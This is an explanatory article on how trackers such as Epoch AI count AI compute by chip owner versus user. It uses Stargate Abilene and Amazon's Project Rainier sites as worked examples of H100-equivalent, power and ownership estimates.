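# How trackers of AI compute attribute rented clusters to cloud owners and AI developers

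## What it means to say a company has AI compute

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. Researchers and policymakers try to track how much each company has because compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress. But the companies best known for their models mostly rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic "own very little of the hardware they use", according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), an update from Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on the AI industry. A count of compute by company therefore depends on whether rented chips are attributed to the company that owns them or the company that uses them.

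Stargate Abilene, for example, is a campus of eight data center buildings in Abilene, Texas. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion construction program involving OpenAI, the cloud and database company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The data center startup Crusoe built the campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a public database of large AI data centers, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The entry puts the campus's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips as of November 2026.

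All three companies describe the site as theirs. When the first phase opened, Crusoe (2025) announced that its "flagship Abilene data center" was live and that the campus was running on Oracle's cloud. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* calls the site "Stargate I" and describes OpenAI's training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests) there. None of these statements is false, but someone who counted the site's chips once for each company would turn one million H100s' worth of chips into three million.

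### From the building to the customer

Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund construction of the buildings at Abilene. JPMorgan lent $2.3 billion and then another $7 billion, according to the technology writer Siegler, who quotes a report in The Information. Oracle agreed to lease the campus for 15 years and to rent the chips inside it to OpenAI. Oracle first had to buy those chips, about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s for roughly $40 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, a Reuters story that relays the Financial Times. The people and businesses who pay OpenAI for answers also use the chips in a sense, though no one would say that they have them.

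The buildings and the chips have different owners. The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility* names Blue Owl and Crusoe as the owners of the facility. Trackers of AI compute focus on the hardware, and Epoch AI warns in its field definitions that the chip owner is "not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility".

Most chip owners in chains like this one are hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest stocks of data center computing: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies with smaller stocks whose main business is renting out AI chips. The most important tenants here are frontier developers, or labs, which build the most capable models. Another company may stand between owner and tenant. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership notes that Microsoft acquires some computing capacity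 from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. In that case, the neocloud owns the chips, Microsoft is the intermediary, and Microsoft's customer uses them.

A project's name or address does not establish who owns the chips and who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), announcements from 2025 name SoftBank as the hardware owner at two of the seven US Stargate sites, Oracle as the owner at the other five, and OpenAI as the user of all seven. At Abilene, OpenAI dropped a planned expansion, and Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe for a 900-megawatt site next door, so "Crusoe's chips in Abilene" could soon refer to chips used by two different tenants. A lab can also lease directly from a data center developer. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (August 2026) reported a lease between OpenAI and SB Energy, with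 no cloud company named as the leaseholder. A campus lease does not by itself determine who will own the chips inside. Tenants can also use chips over the network, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

Labs rent compute mainly because building a data center campus is so expensive. Crusoe expected to spend about $12 billion on the Abilene buildings, excluding chips, its chief executive told Bloomberg Businessweek in an article reprinted by EnergyNow (2025). With Oracle's $40 billion chip order, the campus costs about three times the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. (Epoch AI's estimate for buildings and hardware together is lower, at $31.2 billion, but it assumes a flat cost per gigawatt and is still almost double OpenAI's cloud spending.) A rental contract, typically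 about five years long, spreads that cost and brings in companies that already know how to run data centers, which OpenAI had relied on Microsoft to do. Companies usually say they are "buying" compute when they mean contracting for capacity, so a headline about a lab buying compute is not evidence that it owns any chips.

### Four decisions behind any tally

Anyone who counts compute by company has to answer four questions, whether or not they write the answers down.

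1. Which companies does the count cover?
2. Which right over a chip makes it theirs?
3. On what date?
4. In what unit?

Which companies appear on a list of those with AI compute depends on whether it covers chip owners or AI labs. A list of chip owners has Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta near the top and barely includes OpenAI. A list of labs includes OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, two divisions that can use only part of their parent companies' chips. Crusoe built the Abilene site, but that doesn't qualify it for either list.

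A company can be said to have AI compute if it owns the chips or if it can run work on them. All of the compute at Abilene is attributed to Oracle if a tracker counts by ownership, and to OpenAI if it counts by use. Both methods are defensible, and the trackers' written rules differ on which to use. The choice of date or unit can also change a figure by a third or more.

### Capacity and the work done with it

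Compute capacity is the number of operations per second that a set of chips could perform at their peak, while compute consumed is the total number they actually perform over a period such as a day or a year. Abilene's estimated capacity is about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. If every chip ran at its peak for 24 hours, the campus would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The actual daily total will be lower because chips wait for data, break down or sit idle between jobs.

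Tallies of AI compute by company nearly always measure capacity, even when the word "use" appears in the title. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines used chips as those operationally available to a developer, and does not model how busy they are. A lab that rents 100,000 chips and leaves a tenth of them idle is still counted as having 100,000. Epoch AI puts the average power consumption of the data centers in its database at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which gives a rough sense of the gap between capacity and use. But power consumption is only a loose guide to useful work, and two labs with equal capacity may get quite different amounts of research out of it.

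### The H100-equivalent

Companies run many kinds of chip, so a plain chip count means little. Google designs its own, the TPU; Amazon has Trainium; Nvidia sells a new generation every year or two. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. The formula is short:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

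An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI (2026), in its example, counts one million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). At Abilene, each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so roughly 400,000 chips equal just over one million H100e. For older chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead.

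Two easy misreadings of the source material can each double an estimate. The first concerns chip speed. Nvidia's data sheets normally quote speed "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Most work gets no benefit from it, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers halves the quoted number. The second concerns the name GB200, which can mean a "superchip" that contains two processors or, in loose industry usage, one of the two. If Oracle's 400,000 GB200s were superchips, Abilene would hold about two million H100e. But Crusoe disclosed 50,000 processors per building, or 400,000 across eight buildings, which suggests that Oracle's figure counts individual processors.

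A peak specification also leaves out much of what makes a chip useful, including how much memory it has, how quickly data moves in and out of that memory, and how well thousands of chips exchange results. For example, IFP, a US think tank, describes the H200 as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100. Because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, each counts as exactly 1.00 H100e. Yet in the August 2025 price survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI uses, an H100 rented for $1.30 an hour and an H200 for $1.60.

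H100e suits training better than inference. It measures computing speed on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, which is the format most frontier training runs use, as far as Epoch AI can tell. Inference more often uses smaller number formats and depends more on memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips. H100e remains the standard for company totals and is reasonable for that purpose, but a 10 percent difference between two fleets of mixed chips is too small to establish a real difference in what they can do.

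### IT power

Companies seldom disclose how many chips they have, but they do disclose power capacity in megawatts. IT power, the peak electrical power available to servers and network equipment, is the figure most directly related to compute. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and other building loads, and is usually 20 to 50 percent higher. When two of Abilene's buildings were running, Epoch AI's database listed them at 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power. The complete campus is 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. Announcements often don't specify which measure they use, and Epoch AI found both among the published figures for the Stargate sites.

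When the type of chip is known, multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs gives a cluster's total power. A GB200 server draws about 1,833 watts per processor, and Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the rest of the IT equipment, which makes about 2,090 watts. At that rate, 50,000 processors need roughly 104 megawatts, close to the 103 megawatts Crusoe gives for a building at Abilene. For labs that publish only their power, trackers estimate the number of chips by dividing the total power by the power per chip.

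Converting megawatts to H100e requires knowing, or guessing well, which chips the power feeds. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic is the main user, has the most IT power of any site in Epoch AI's database, at 1,037 megawatts. Abilene has a fifth less power but ranks higher by estimated capacity, with 1.02 million H100e against New Carlisle's 818,000, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips deliver fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

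### Chips sold and chips running

Nvidia and other chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the cloud company that will run the chips. Assembly, shipping and installation follow. The time from recorded sale to operation is the deployment lag, and there is little good evidence on it. In May 2025, CoreWeave disclosed a gap of about three months between delivery and first income, which it had cut to weeks by the end of the year. New hardware can take longer to deploy. Early in 2025, overheating reportedly delayed the installation of many GB200 racks for months after cloud companies had received them.

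Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold across the whole industry by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation, assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and operation.

The Abilene site is one example of the lag. Oracle began delivering racks there in June 2025, and by July OpenAI was running early workloads on them. On September 30, Crusoe said the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was up and running. Epoch AI counts only Building 1 from that month, because satellite images still showed construction equipment around Building 2.

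| Date | Buildings operating | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite images |
| Dec 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255,000 | Completion date in a Texas building filing, satellite images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509,000 | Oracle's April statement plus one month |
| Sep 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
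| Nov 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 | Building 3's pace, applied to Building 8 |

Epoch AI revises these dates as evidence arrives. In a report of April 17, 2026, it counted four buildings as operating. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were running, enough for two buildings, and the database now dates Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. The most recent row is the least certain. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would take as long as Building 3 had taken from the same stage of construction. A quarter of the million H100e now credited to the campus depends on that assumption, whether the compute is attributed to Oracle or to OpenAI.

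## Choosing whether to count by owner, by user, or by both

Epoch AI counts rented chips by owner and by user, in separate datasets. Under the owner convention, a chip counts toward the company that owns it, no matter who uses it. Under the user convention, it counts toward the organization that uses it for research, training or inference, whether that organization rents the chip or gets it from a parent company.

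### The rules as written

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* "tracks ownership, not usage", while its *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading labs have available, whoever owns it. Epoch AI also has two older databases that list individual machines and sites instead of company totals. GPU Clusters, which covers AI supercomputers, and AI Data Centers, which has the Abilene entry, both record the owner in one field and the users in another.

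| Dataset | A chip that a lab rents from a cloud company | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Chip Owners | Counts for the cloud company | Five US hyperscalers, xAI, Chinese customers as a group, and "Other" |
| AI Chip Users | Counts for the lab | Five US labs |
| GPU Clusters | Cloud company in the owner field, lab in the users field | More than 500 clusters |
| AI Data Centers | The same two fields, repeated for each dated quantity of chips | 96 large sites |

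OpenAI and Anthropic have no row in the owners dataset. The chips they rent are counted under Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, or under "Other", which includes neoclouds such as CoreWeave. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the only lab with its own row. SpaceX has since acquired it, and it is now called SpaceXAI.

In the users dataset, each lab's figure is a sum:

lab's compute = compute it rents from other companies + compute its parent company allocates to it

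When chips are counted by user, those that a parent company rents to outsiders don't count toward its own AI lab. If Google rents a thousand TPUs to Anthropic, they count toward Anthropic's total and not Google DeepMind's, although they still count toward Google's total under the owner convention.

Trackers attribute some chips to a company when they count by owner but to nobody when they count by user. Meta, for example, runs large AI models to choose which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI tries to exclude that work from its figure for Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its dataset has no row for the rest of Meta. The five labs' figures therefore don't add up to the world's compute, and the remaining chips are not idle. The dataset also omits Chinese labs, which Epoch AI says reflects how far its research has progressed rather than its priorities.

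GPU Clusters and AI Data Centers record owners and users in separate fields. In GPU Clusters, a company that rents a machine long-term is a user, however long the rental lasts. A joint venture can have several owners, and "Cloud" in the user field means the owner offers the machine publicly. AI Data Centers records an owner and a user for each dated quantity of chips, so adding a new tenant doesn't erase the old one. It also labels how certain each attribution is.

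Totaling either database by the company in each entry's name is risky. Epoch AI puts the owner first in a GPU cluster's name, but the Abilene campus, in the other database, has its user's name first. An entry may also cover more than one tenant, because Epoch AI defines a data center as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or a facility operator, regardless of who the tenants are.

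### From a note about renting to a separate count

Trackers counted by owner first because sales were the best evidence. An early Epoch AI estimate, with data to July 2024, started with the $111 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia had reported over ten quarters. About 80 to 85 percent of that came from AI chips. Epoch AI divided the AI chip revenue by a price per chip to get the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s, then split that total among large technology companies according to their shares of Nvidia's revenue. It added Google's TPUs using analysts' estimates.

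No tenant appears anywhere in that calculation. In a note beside the chart, Epoch AI added that the owners rented out a large portion of the compute, and it named OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, but it put no number on the rentals. Even the owners took some guesswork. Nvidia's filings described its largest customers anonymously, and some of its buyers were resellers such as Supermicro. (These early figures also compare chips by their 16-bit speed, so they don't run on smoothly into the later ones.)

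*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 paper behind GPU Clusters, has the same bias toward owners. Its best-known finding about who has compute is that the share of AI supercomputer performance owned by companies rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The paper notes that ownership does not determine access, since researchers can rent machines through the cloud, though renting more than a few thousand chips is often too expensive for academics. Its dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and covered it unevenly, so the paper does not compare individual companies.

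Epoch AI published the company totals in 2026. In April, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presented a count by owner that included Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's and Google's. Epoch AI also promised an analysis of how much compute the labs used. In May, it published a newsletter article with first estimates of how much the labs "rent or use, not how much they own", and warned that these were more tentative than its standard data work. It released the users dataset on September 3.

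For the owner count, Epoch AI mostly divides the world's chip sales among buyers. For the user count, it estimates each lab's total from whatever evidence exists, such as the lab's power capacity, its cloud bill or its parent company's fleet. The method does not ensure that the two counts agree.

### The two lists in the AI 2027 forecast

A year before the owners dataset, Dean (2025) divided the world's AI compute by both owner and end-user in *Compute Forecast*. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean defines owners as entities that own and operate AI clusters, and end-users as entities that use them for their own AI work.

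Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are listed only as owners, while OpenAI and Anthropic are listed only as end-users. Google and Meta are each listed once as an owner but twice as an end-user, once for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and once for everything else. xAI is in both lists. The list of owners also includes an unnamed "Leading AI Company", because Dean expected the most successful lab to start building its own data centers in late 2026 or 2027.

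Dean's lists of owners and users both end with "Rest of the US" and "Rest of the world", so each is meant to cover every chip. Epoch AI's users dataset has no such categories. Dean's design is better for checking an owner count against a user count, even though its estimates are rougher.

Those estimates are for the end of 2024, which, unlike the 2027 forecast date, had already passed when Dean wrote. The world then had about 8.5 million H100e, of which Google owned 21 percent, Microsoft 13 percent and Meta about the same. On the list that counts by user, OpenAI had about 5 percent. Dean based this on reports of OpenAI's costs, which implied an average of 250,000 rented H100s over the year, and assumed that the number had risen to 460,000 by December. For Google and Meta, Dean simply assumed that about 30 percent of each fleet went to AGI development.

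Epoch AI has since published its own figures for the same date. Dean's numbers for Google and Meta in the table come from multiplying out the shares.

| Lab, end of 2024 | Dean (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) | Epoch AI's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 |
| Google DeepMind | about 540,000 | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 |
| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 |
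| Meta's frontier lab | about 330,000 | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 |
| xAI | 200,000 | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 |

Four of the five estimates fall inside Epoch AI's ranges, which is a decent result for an early attempt, though the ranges are wide. The exception is Anthropic, and much of the gap could come from one cluster. Dean counts about 400,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had recently added as Anthropic's, which would equal about 260,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Epoch AI instead worked from Anthropic's reported cloud spending, which would give a lower figure if the cluster was only partly running at the end of 2024 or Anthropic was not yet paying for all of it.

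### Tallies whose rules are not public

Commercial research firms produce many of the numbers that appear in the press, and their conventions are harder to establish. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* mentions private databases from SemiAnalysis and The Information, as well as Omdia's tracker of chip shipments. The paper notes that such databases usually do not disclose their methods or sources.

Two published estimates count by buyer, which is a version of counting by owner. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100), Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI uses these figures in its owner count. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. OpenAI is absent from Omdia's figures, although it was renting a large part of what Microsoft bought.

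SemiAnalysis assigns chips to users. Epoch AI cites its estimates that about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 went to Meta Superintelligence Labs and that roughly 40 percent of Google's capacity went to training at DeepMind. SemiAnalysis has not published how it decides which lab to assign a chip to, which makes some of its figures hard to interpret. For example, its model attributes a small amount of Meta's 2024 compute to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which did not exist under that name in 2024, and Epoch AI could not tell what the allocation meant. Such figures can be used as evidence about the size of a lab's share, but they can't safely go into a table next to figures with a stated rule.

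Nvidia has also once attributed revenue to a tenant of its cloud customers, though it gave no figure. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

### Matching the count to the question

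An owner count is the right one for questions about who can sell, withhold or redirect chips. For example, SpaceX owned the Colossus data centers near Memphis and had used them for its own lab. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. It then agreed to rent 110,000 more chips to Google from October, according to Epoch AI. A user count in April would have shown a lab with a great deal of compute, but only an owner count would have shown who could redirect it.

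Once the contract began, though, the owner count did not help in judging what SpaceXAI could train. A user count is the right one for questions about who can train or serve models, because a lab can run experiments on a chip it rents but not on one its parent has rented to a competitor. In May, 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 moved from one lab to another in the user count, while the owner count stayed the same.

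The distinction between owner and user matters even within one company. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total according to Epoch AI. That figure is useful for judging how much capacity Google can offer to customers or withhold from them. It is much less useful for judging how much compute DeepMind can put into its next model, because DeepMind shares those chips with Google's products and its cloud business.

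The choice also affects estimates of each country's share of compute. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but cautioned that this excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Dean tried to include such use for the end of 2024, and estimated that China's four largest technology companies owned 9 percent of the world's compute while China as a whole used 14 percent. The difference comes from assuming that China used about half of the chips in the "Rest of the world" category, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. That assumption is a guess, and the Epoch AI and Dean estimates are for different years. Still, assessing whether export controls limit what Chinese labs can train requires an estimate of use, even a poor one, rather than a figure for ownership alone.

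### Whether owners control their chips

Epoch AI says the goal of its owners dataset is to show "which companies control the world's AI compute". It attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria" and advises against using the figures to value companies' assets. Its publications use "own" and "control" interchangeably. One chart shows that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In a newsletter post about the same dataset, Epoch AI wrote that the five "now control about two-thirds of the world's compute".

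The owner of a rented cluster may not control how it is used. A lab with a long, exclusive contract decides whether the chips train a new model, run experiments or serve customers, and the owner can't give them to a rival, even briefly. Epoch AI estimates that two tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

The lack of strict legal criteria makes the tension worse. Some of xAI's data centers have outside co-owners, and so will Hyperion, a site that Meta is building. Epoch AI attributes such compute to the technology company, which is sensible if the aim is to show who is in charge. But by the same reasoning, it could attribute the compute at Abilene to OpenAI rather than Oracle. Attributing rented compute to the cloud owner is therefore a convention that Epoch AI chose. It is a good convention, but it is based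 on ownership, loosely defined, and "control" is too strong a word for that.

The users dataset is also an imperfect measure of control. In discussing OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI asks whether to count only the compute that they "directly procure and control". When a cloud company uses chips to run a lab's models for its own customers, Epoch AI attributes the chips according to who pays for them. Anthropic's total therefore includes such chips, even though Anthropic may be unable to move them to research.

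There is still a good case for using ownership to measure power over compute. The owner chooses the tenant, which matters a great deal when capacity is scarce. When a contract ends, the owner decides whether to renew it and at what price, or whether to rent to someone else. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and many other labs depend almost entirely on the hyperscalers for access to compute. A lab's existing contracts protect the compute it already has, but if it wants to triple that next year, it depends on what owners are willing to offer.

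Ownership is also usually easier to establish than use. In AI Data Centers, Epoch AI has named an owner for 86 of the 96 sites and a user for 71. The gap is wider for individual quantities of chips, with owners named for 88 percent and users for 65 percent. Estimates of company totals are also more precise for owners. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 is 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e, so the upper bound is about 1.4 times the lower. For the compute available to DeepMind, the upper bound is 2.5 times the lower. OpenAI is a partial exception because it has disclosed its own power capacity, which is more direct evidence than exists for most owners.

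That advantage may shrink. Epoch AI currently assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, on the reasonable assumption that the company that commissions a custom chip keeps it. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, plans to sell some to other customers. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes a securities filing about supplies that begin in 2027. Those chips should be counted under Anthropic if Anthropic buys them, but under Google if Google buys them and rents them out. The phrase "Google TPU capacity" in the title fits either arrangement. Epoch AI has said it will revisit its rule.

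Ownership is a fair proxy for control over where compute goes in the next round of contracts, but a poor proxy for control over how it is used this year. A tally with only one column should label it "owns" or "uses", not "controls". Recording both owner and user, as AI Data Centers does, is better. The most useful addition would be a third column for the date the tenant's contract ends, which neither GPU Clusters nor AI Data Centers records. Without that date, a lab with four years left on an exclusive contract looks the same in a table of users as a lab with four months left, and their cloud providers look the same in a table of owners.

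## Finding out who owns and who uses a data center

Few sources name both the owner and the user of a data center. Even after analyzing a site thoroughly, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which lab uses it or how much of it the lab uses, because labs and cloud companies often keep their rental arrangements secret.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Trackers usually start with statements by the companies involved. These are also the best evidence of who the tenant is, since only the parties have seen the contract. In October 2025, the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, told an interviewer that about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. Builders and suppliers also publish details, as Crusoe did when its 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of chips at Abilene. But companies often announce large round numbers, frequently with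 "up to" in front, and they tend to describe a partnership without explaining who will own what.

Companies word securities filings more carefully, but a lab that isn't publicly traded doesn't have to file them, so evidence about its contracts has to come from its suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces Anthropic's commitments this way. SpaceX disclosed its Colossus agreement with Anthropic in a prospectus, and the data center developer TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. A missing filing is weak evidence that no deal exists. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but not in any of its securities filings.

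Permits are better evidence about buildings than about chips. Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the facility's address, blueprints and owner. The facility's owner also owns the chips at a campus that Amazon builds for itself, but not at Abilene, and applicants have no reason to name a lab that rents the servers. Permits also describe plans, which can change after filing.

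Satellite images are most useful for size and timing. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. They then estimate the IT power from the type and number of cooling units. Epoch AI believes that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The images don't identify the tenant, because a building looks the same from above whoever rents the servers.

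Images sometimes help identify the owner. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings as Amazon's because they matched the company's buildings in Indiana. A site's surroundings are weaker evidence than its building design, because different companies can build near each other. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

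Even a complete list of data center owners would leave most users unidentified. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that regulators can learn "only so much" about how chips are used from their location and ownership, because a few large cloud providers own most of the relevant data centers and rent them out.

Press reports are often the only public source that names a tenant, but the amounts they give can be unreliable even when they name the right parties. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's 400,000 Abilene chips would usually cost about $20 billion, including networking, which is half of what the Financial Times reported. The Financial Times figure may include an expansion or other equipment. Several articles about the same deal don't necessarily corroborate each other, because they may all rely on one reporter's source.

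### Confidence labels and blank fields

Epoch AI labels each owner and user in its AI Data Centers database "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It lists Oracle as Abilene's owner and OpenAI as its user, both labeled "confident". The field definitions don't attach a probability or a standard of evidence to the labels, so the labels give only a rough ranking.

Each label applies to the company's name, not the number of chips. The database separately records whether the type and quantity of chips come from a company's disclosure or from an estimate. For the chips added at Abilene in May 2026, for example, Epoch AI is confident about the owner and the user but estimated both the chip type and the quantity. When Epoch AI doesn't know the chip type, it often infers it from the owner, for example by assuming that a Google site probably contains TPUs. Citing those TPUs as evidence that Google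 owns the chips would be circular.

The November 2026 documentation gives this coverage:

| Type of record | Total | With an owner | With a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center sites | 96 | 86 (90%) | 71 (74%) |
| Dated quantities of chips | 248 | 218 (88%) | 161 (65%) |

These counts include speculative entries, so some of the users named at the 71 sites are little more than guesses. They also weight small and large sites equally. The database covers only an estimated 46 percent of the world's operating AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

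Coverage is lower in GPU Clusters, where Epoch AI gives an owner and users for 284 of 482 records. Some of the gaps are probably deliberate, since Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems to protect its sources. The dataset's "Certainty" field rates how likely a cluster is to exist roughly as described, and doesn't cover who uses it.

A blank user field means that nobody has established who the user is, not that the owner keeps the chips for itself. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which includes an inventory of 9,946 data centers, applies a similar rule to whether a facility hosts AI. It examined 451 candidate observations of AI facilities and found good enough site-level evidence for 181. It classified the facilities without such evidence as unresolved, not as facilities without AI. A tally of compute by user should likewise put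 the 25 sites with no named user in a row marked "unknown".

### Project Rainier in Indiana and Mississippi

Project Rainier is a group of Amazon data centers that supply Trainium2 chips to Anthropic. Its main campus is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon also has two large sites in Mississippi, at Canton and Ridgeland, which Epoch AI considers likely parts of the project. Amazon owns all three sites, but the evidence that Anthropic uses them is much stronger for the Indiana campus.

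Reports on Amazon's Indiana campus consistently name Anthropic as a user. OODA Loop's *Amazon opens $11 billion AI data center in rural Indiana* relays a report that Amazon built the campus exclusively to train and run Anthropic's models. *Amazon’s Constellation of Compute*, which summarizes a New York Times article, calls Anthropic the project's first customer. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic is "the sole or predominant user".

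The size of the Indiana campus is also fairly well established. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the first seven buildings were operating by June 2025, with an estimated capacity of 300,000 H100e. In October, the AWS chief executive gave a figure of about 500,000 chips, which is close to that estimate because a Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e, making the total about 330,000 H100e. By late December, satellite images suggested that four more buildings were running, which brought the total to 471,000 H100e, or about 700,000 chips.

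Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* covers the Canton site. It estimates that five buildings with 214,000 H100e have been operating since June 2025, and lists the user as "Anthropic (speculative)". Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* uses the same label for the second Mississippi site, which reached 171,000 H100e in May 2026.

| Site | Buildings operating | Capacity (H100e) | Date | Listed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
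| New Carlisle, Indiana | 11 | 471,000 | December 2025 | Anthropic |
| Canton, Mississippi | 5 | 214,000 | June 2025 | Anthropic (speculative) |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | 4 | 171,000 | May 2026 | Anthropic (speculative) |

All three estimates come to about 43,000 H100e per building. The Mississippi figures therefore seem to depend on Amazon having filled those buildings the same way it did in Indiana, where the estimate can be checked against a company statement. Epoch AI's usual method of counting cooling units doesn't help, because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

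The evidence that Anthropic uses Canton comes mainly from analysts and one unnamed source. Epoch AI refers to "at least one industry analyst" who attributes the site to Anthropic. Sloan (2025), in *Computer architecture*, quotes a similar claim that three Amazon campuses, with more than 1.3 gigawatts between them, exist solely to train Anthropic's models. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, cites a person familiar with the matter who placed Project Rainier in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. The person did not specify a site in Mississippi, but of the two there, only Canton was operating at the time.

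A better argument for Canton comes from the same article. Albergotti reported that Claude was running on one million Trainium2 chips in October 2025. If about half of those were in Indiana, Canton is a natural candidate for some of the rest, since its estimated capacity is equivalent to about 330,000 Trainium2 chips. But it isn't certain, because Amazon also runs Claude for its own cloud customers and could do that in any of its data centers.

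Epoch AI calls Anthropic's use of Canton speculative in its record for the site, but its methodology for lab totals says it is "still likely" that Anthropic is the exclusive user. The evidence seems to justify more confidence than "speculative" that Anthropic uses Canton at all, but less than "likely" that nobody else does. The safest approach is to give both totals for Anthropic's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, which are about 470,000 H100e from Indiana alone, or about 685,000 if Anthropic also used all of Canton.

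### Joint ventures and special-purpose companies

Outside investors often pay for part of a data center in exchange for part of the ownership. They may do this through a joint venture or through a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold one set of assets and the related debts and contracts. Lenders like this arrangement because it makes clear which payments and equipment back their loans. It complicates tracking, however, because the legal owner may be a little-known company.

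Epoch AI attributes all of Colossus 2, near Memphis, to SpaceXAI "for simplicity", though outside investors own part of it. GPU Clusters also allows every member of a joint venture to be listed as an owner. That is more complete, but anyone who adds up the companies' totals then has to avoid counting the cluster more than once.

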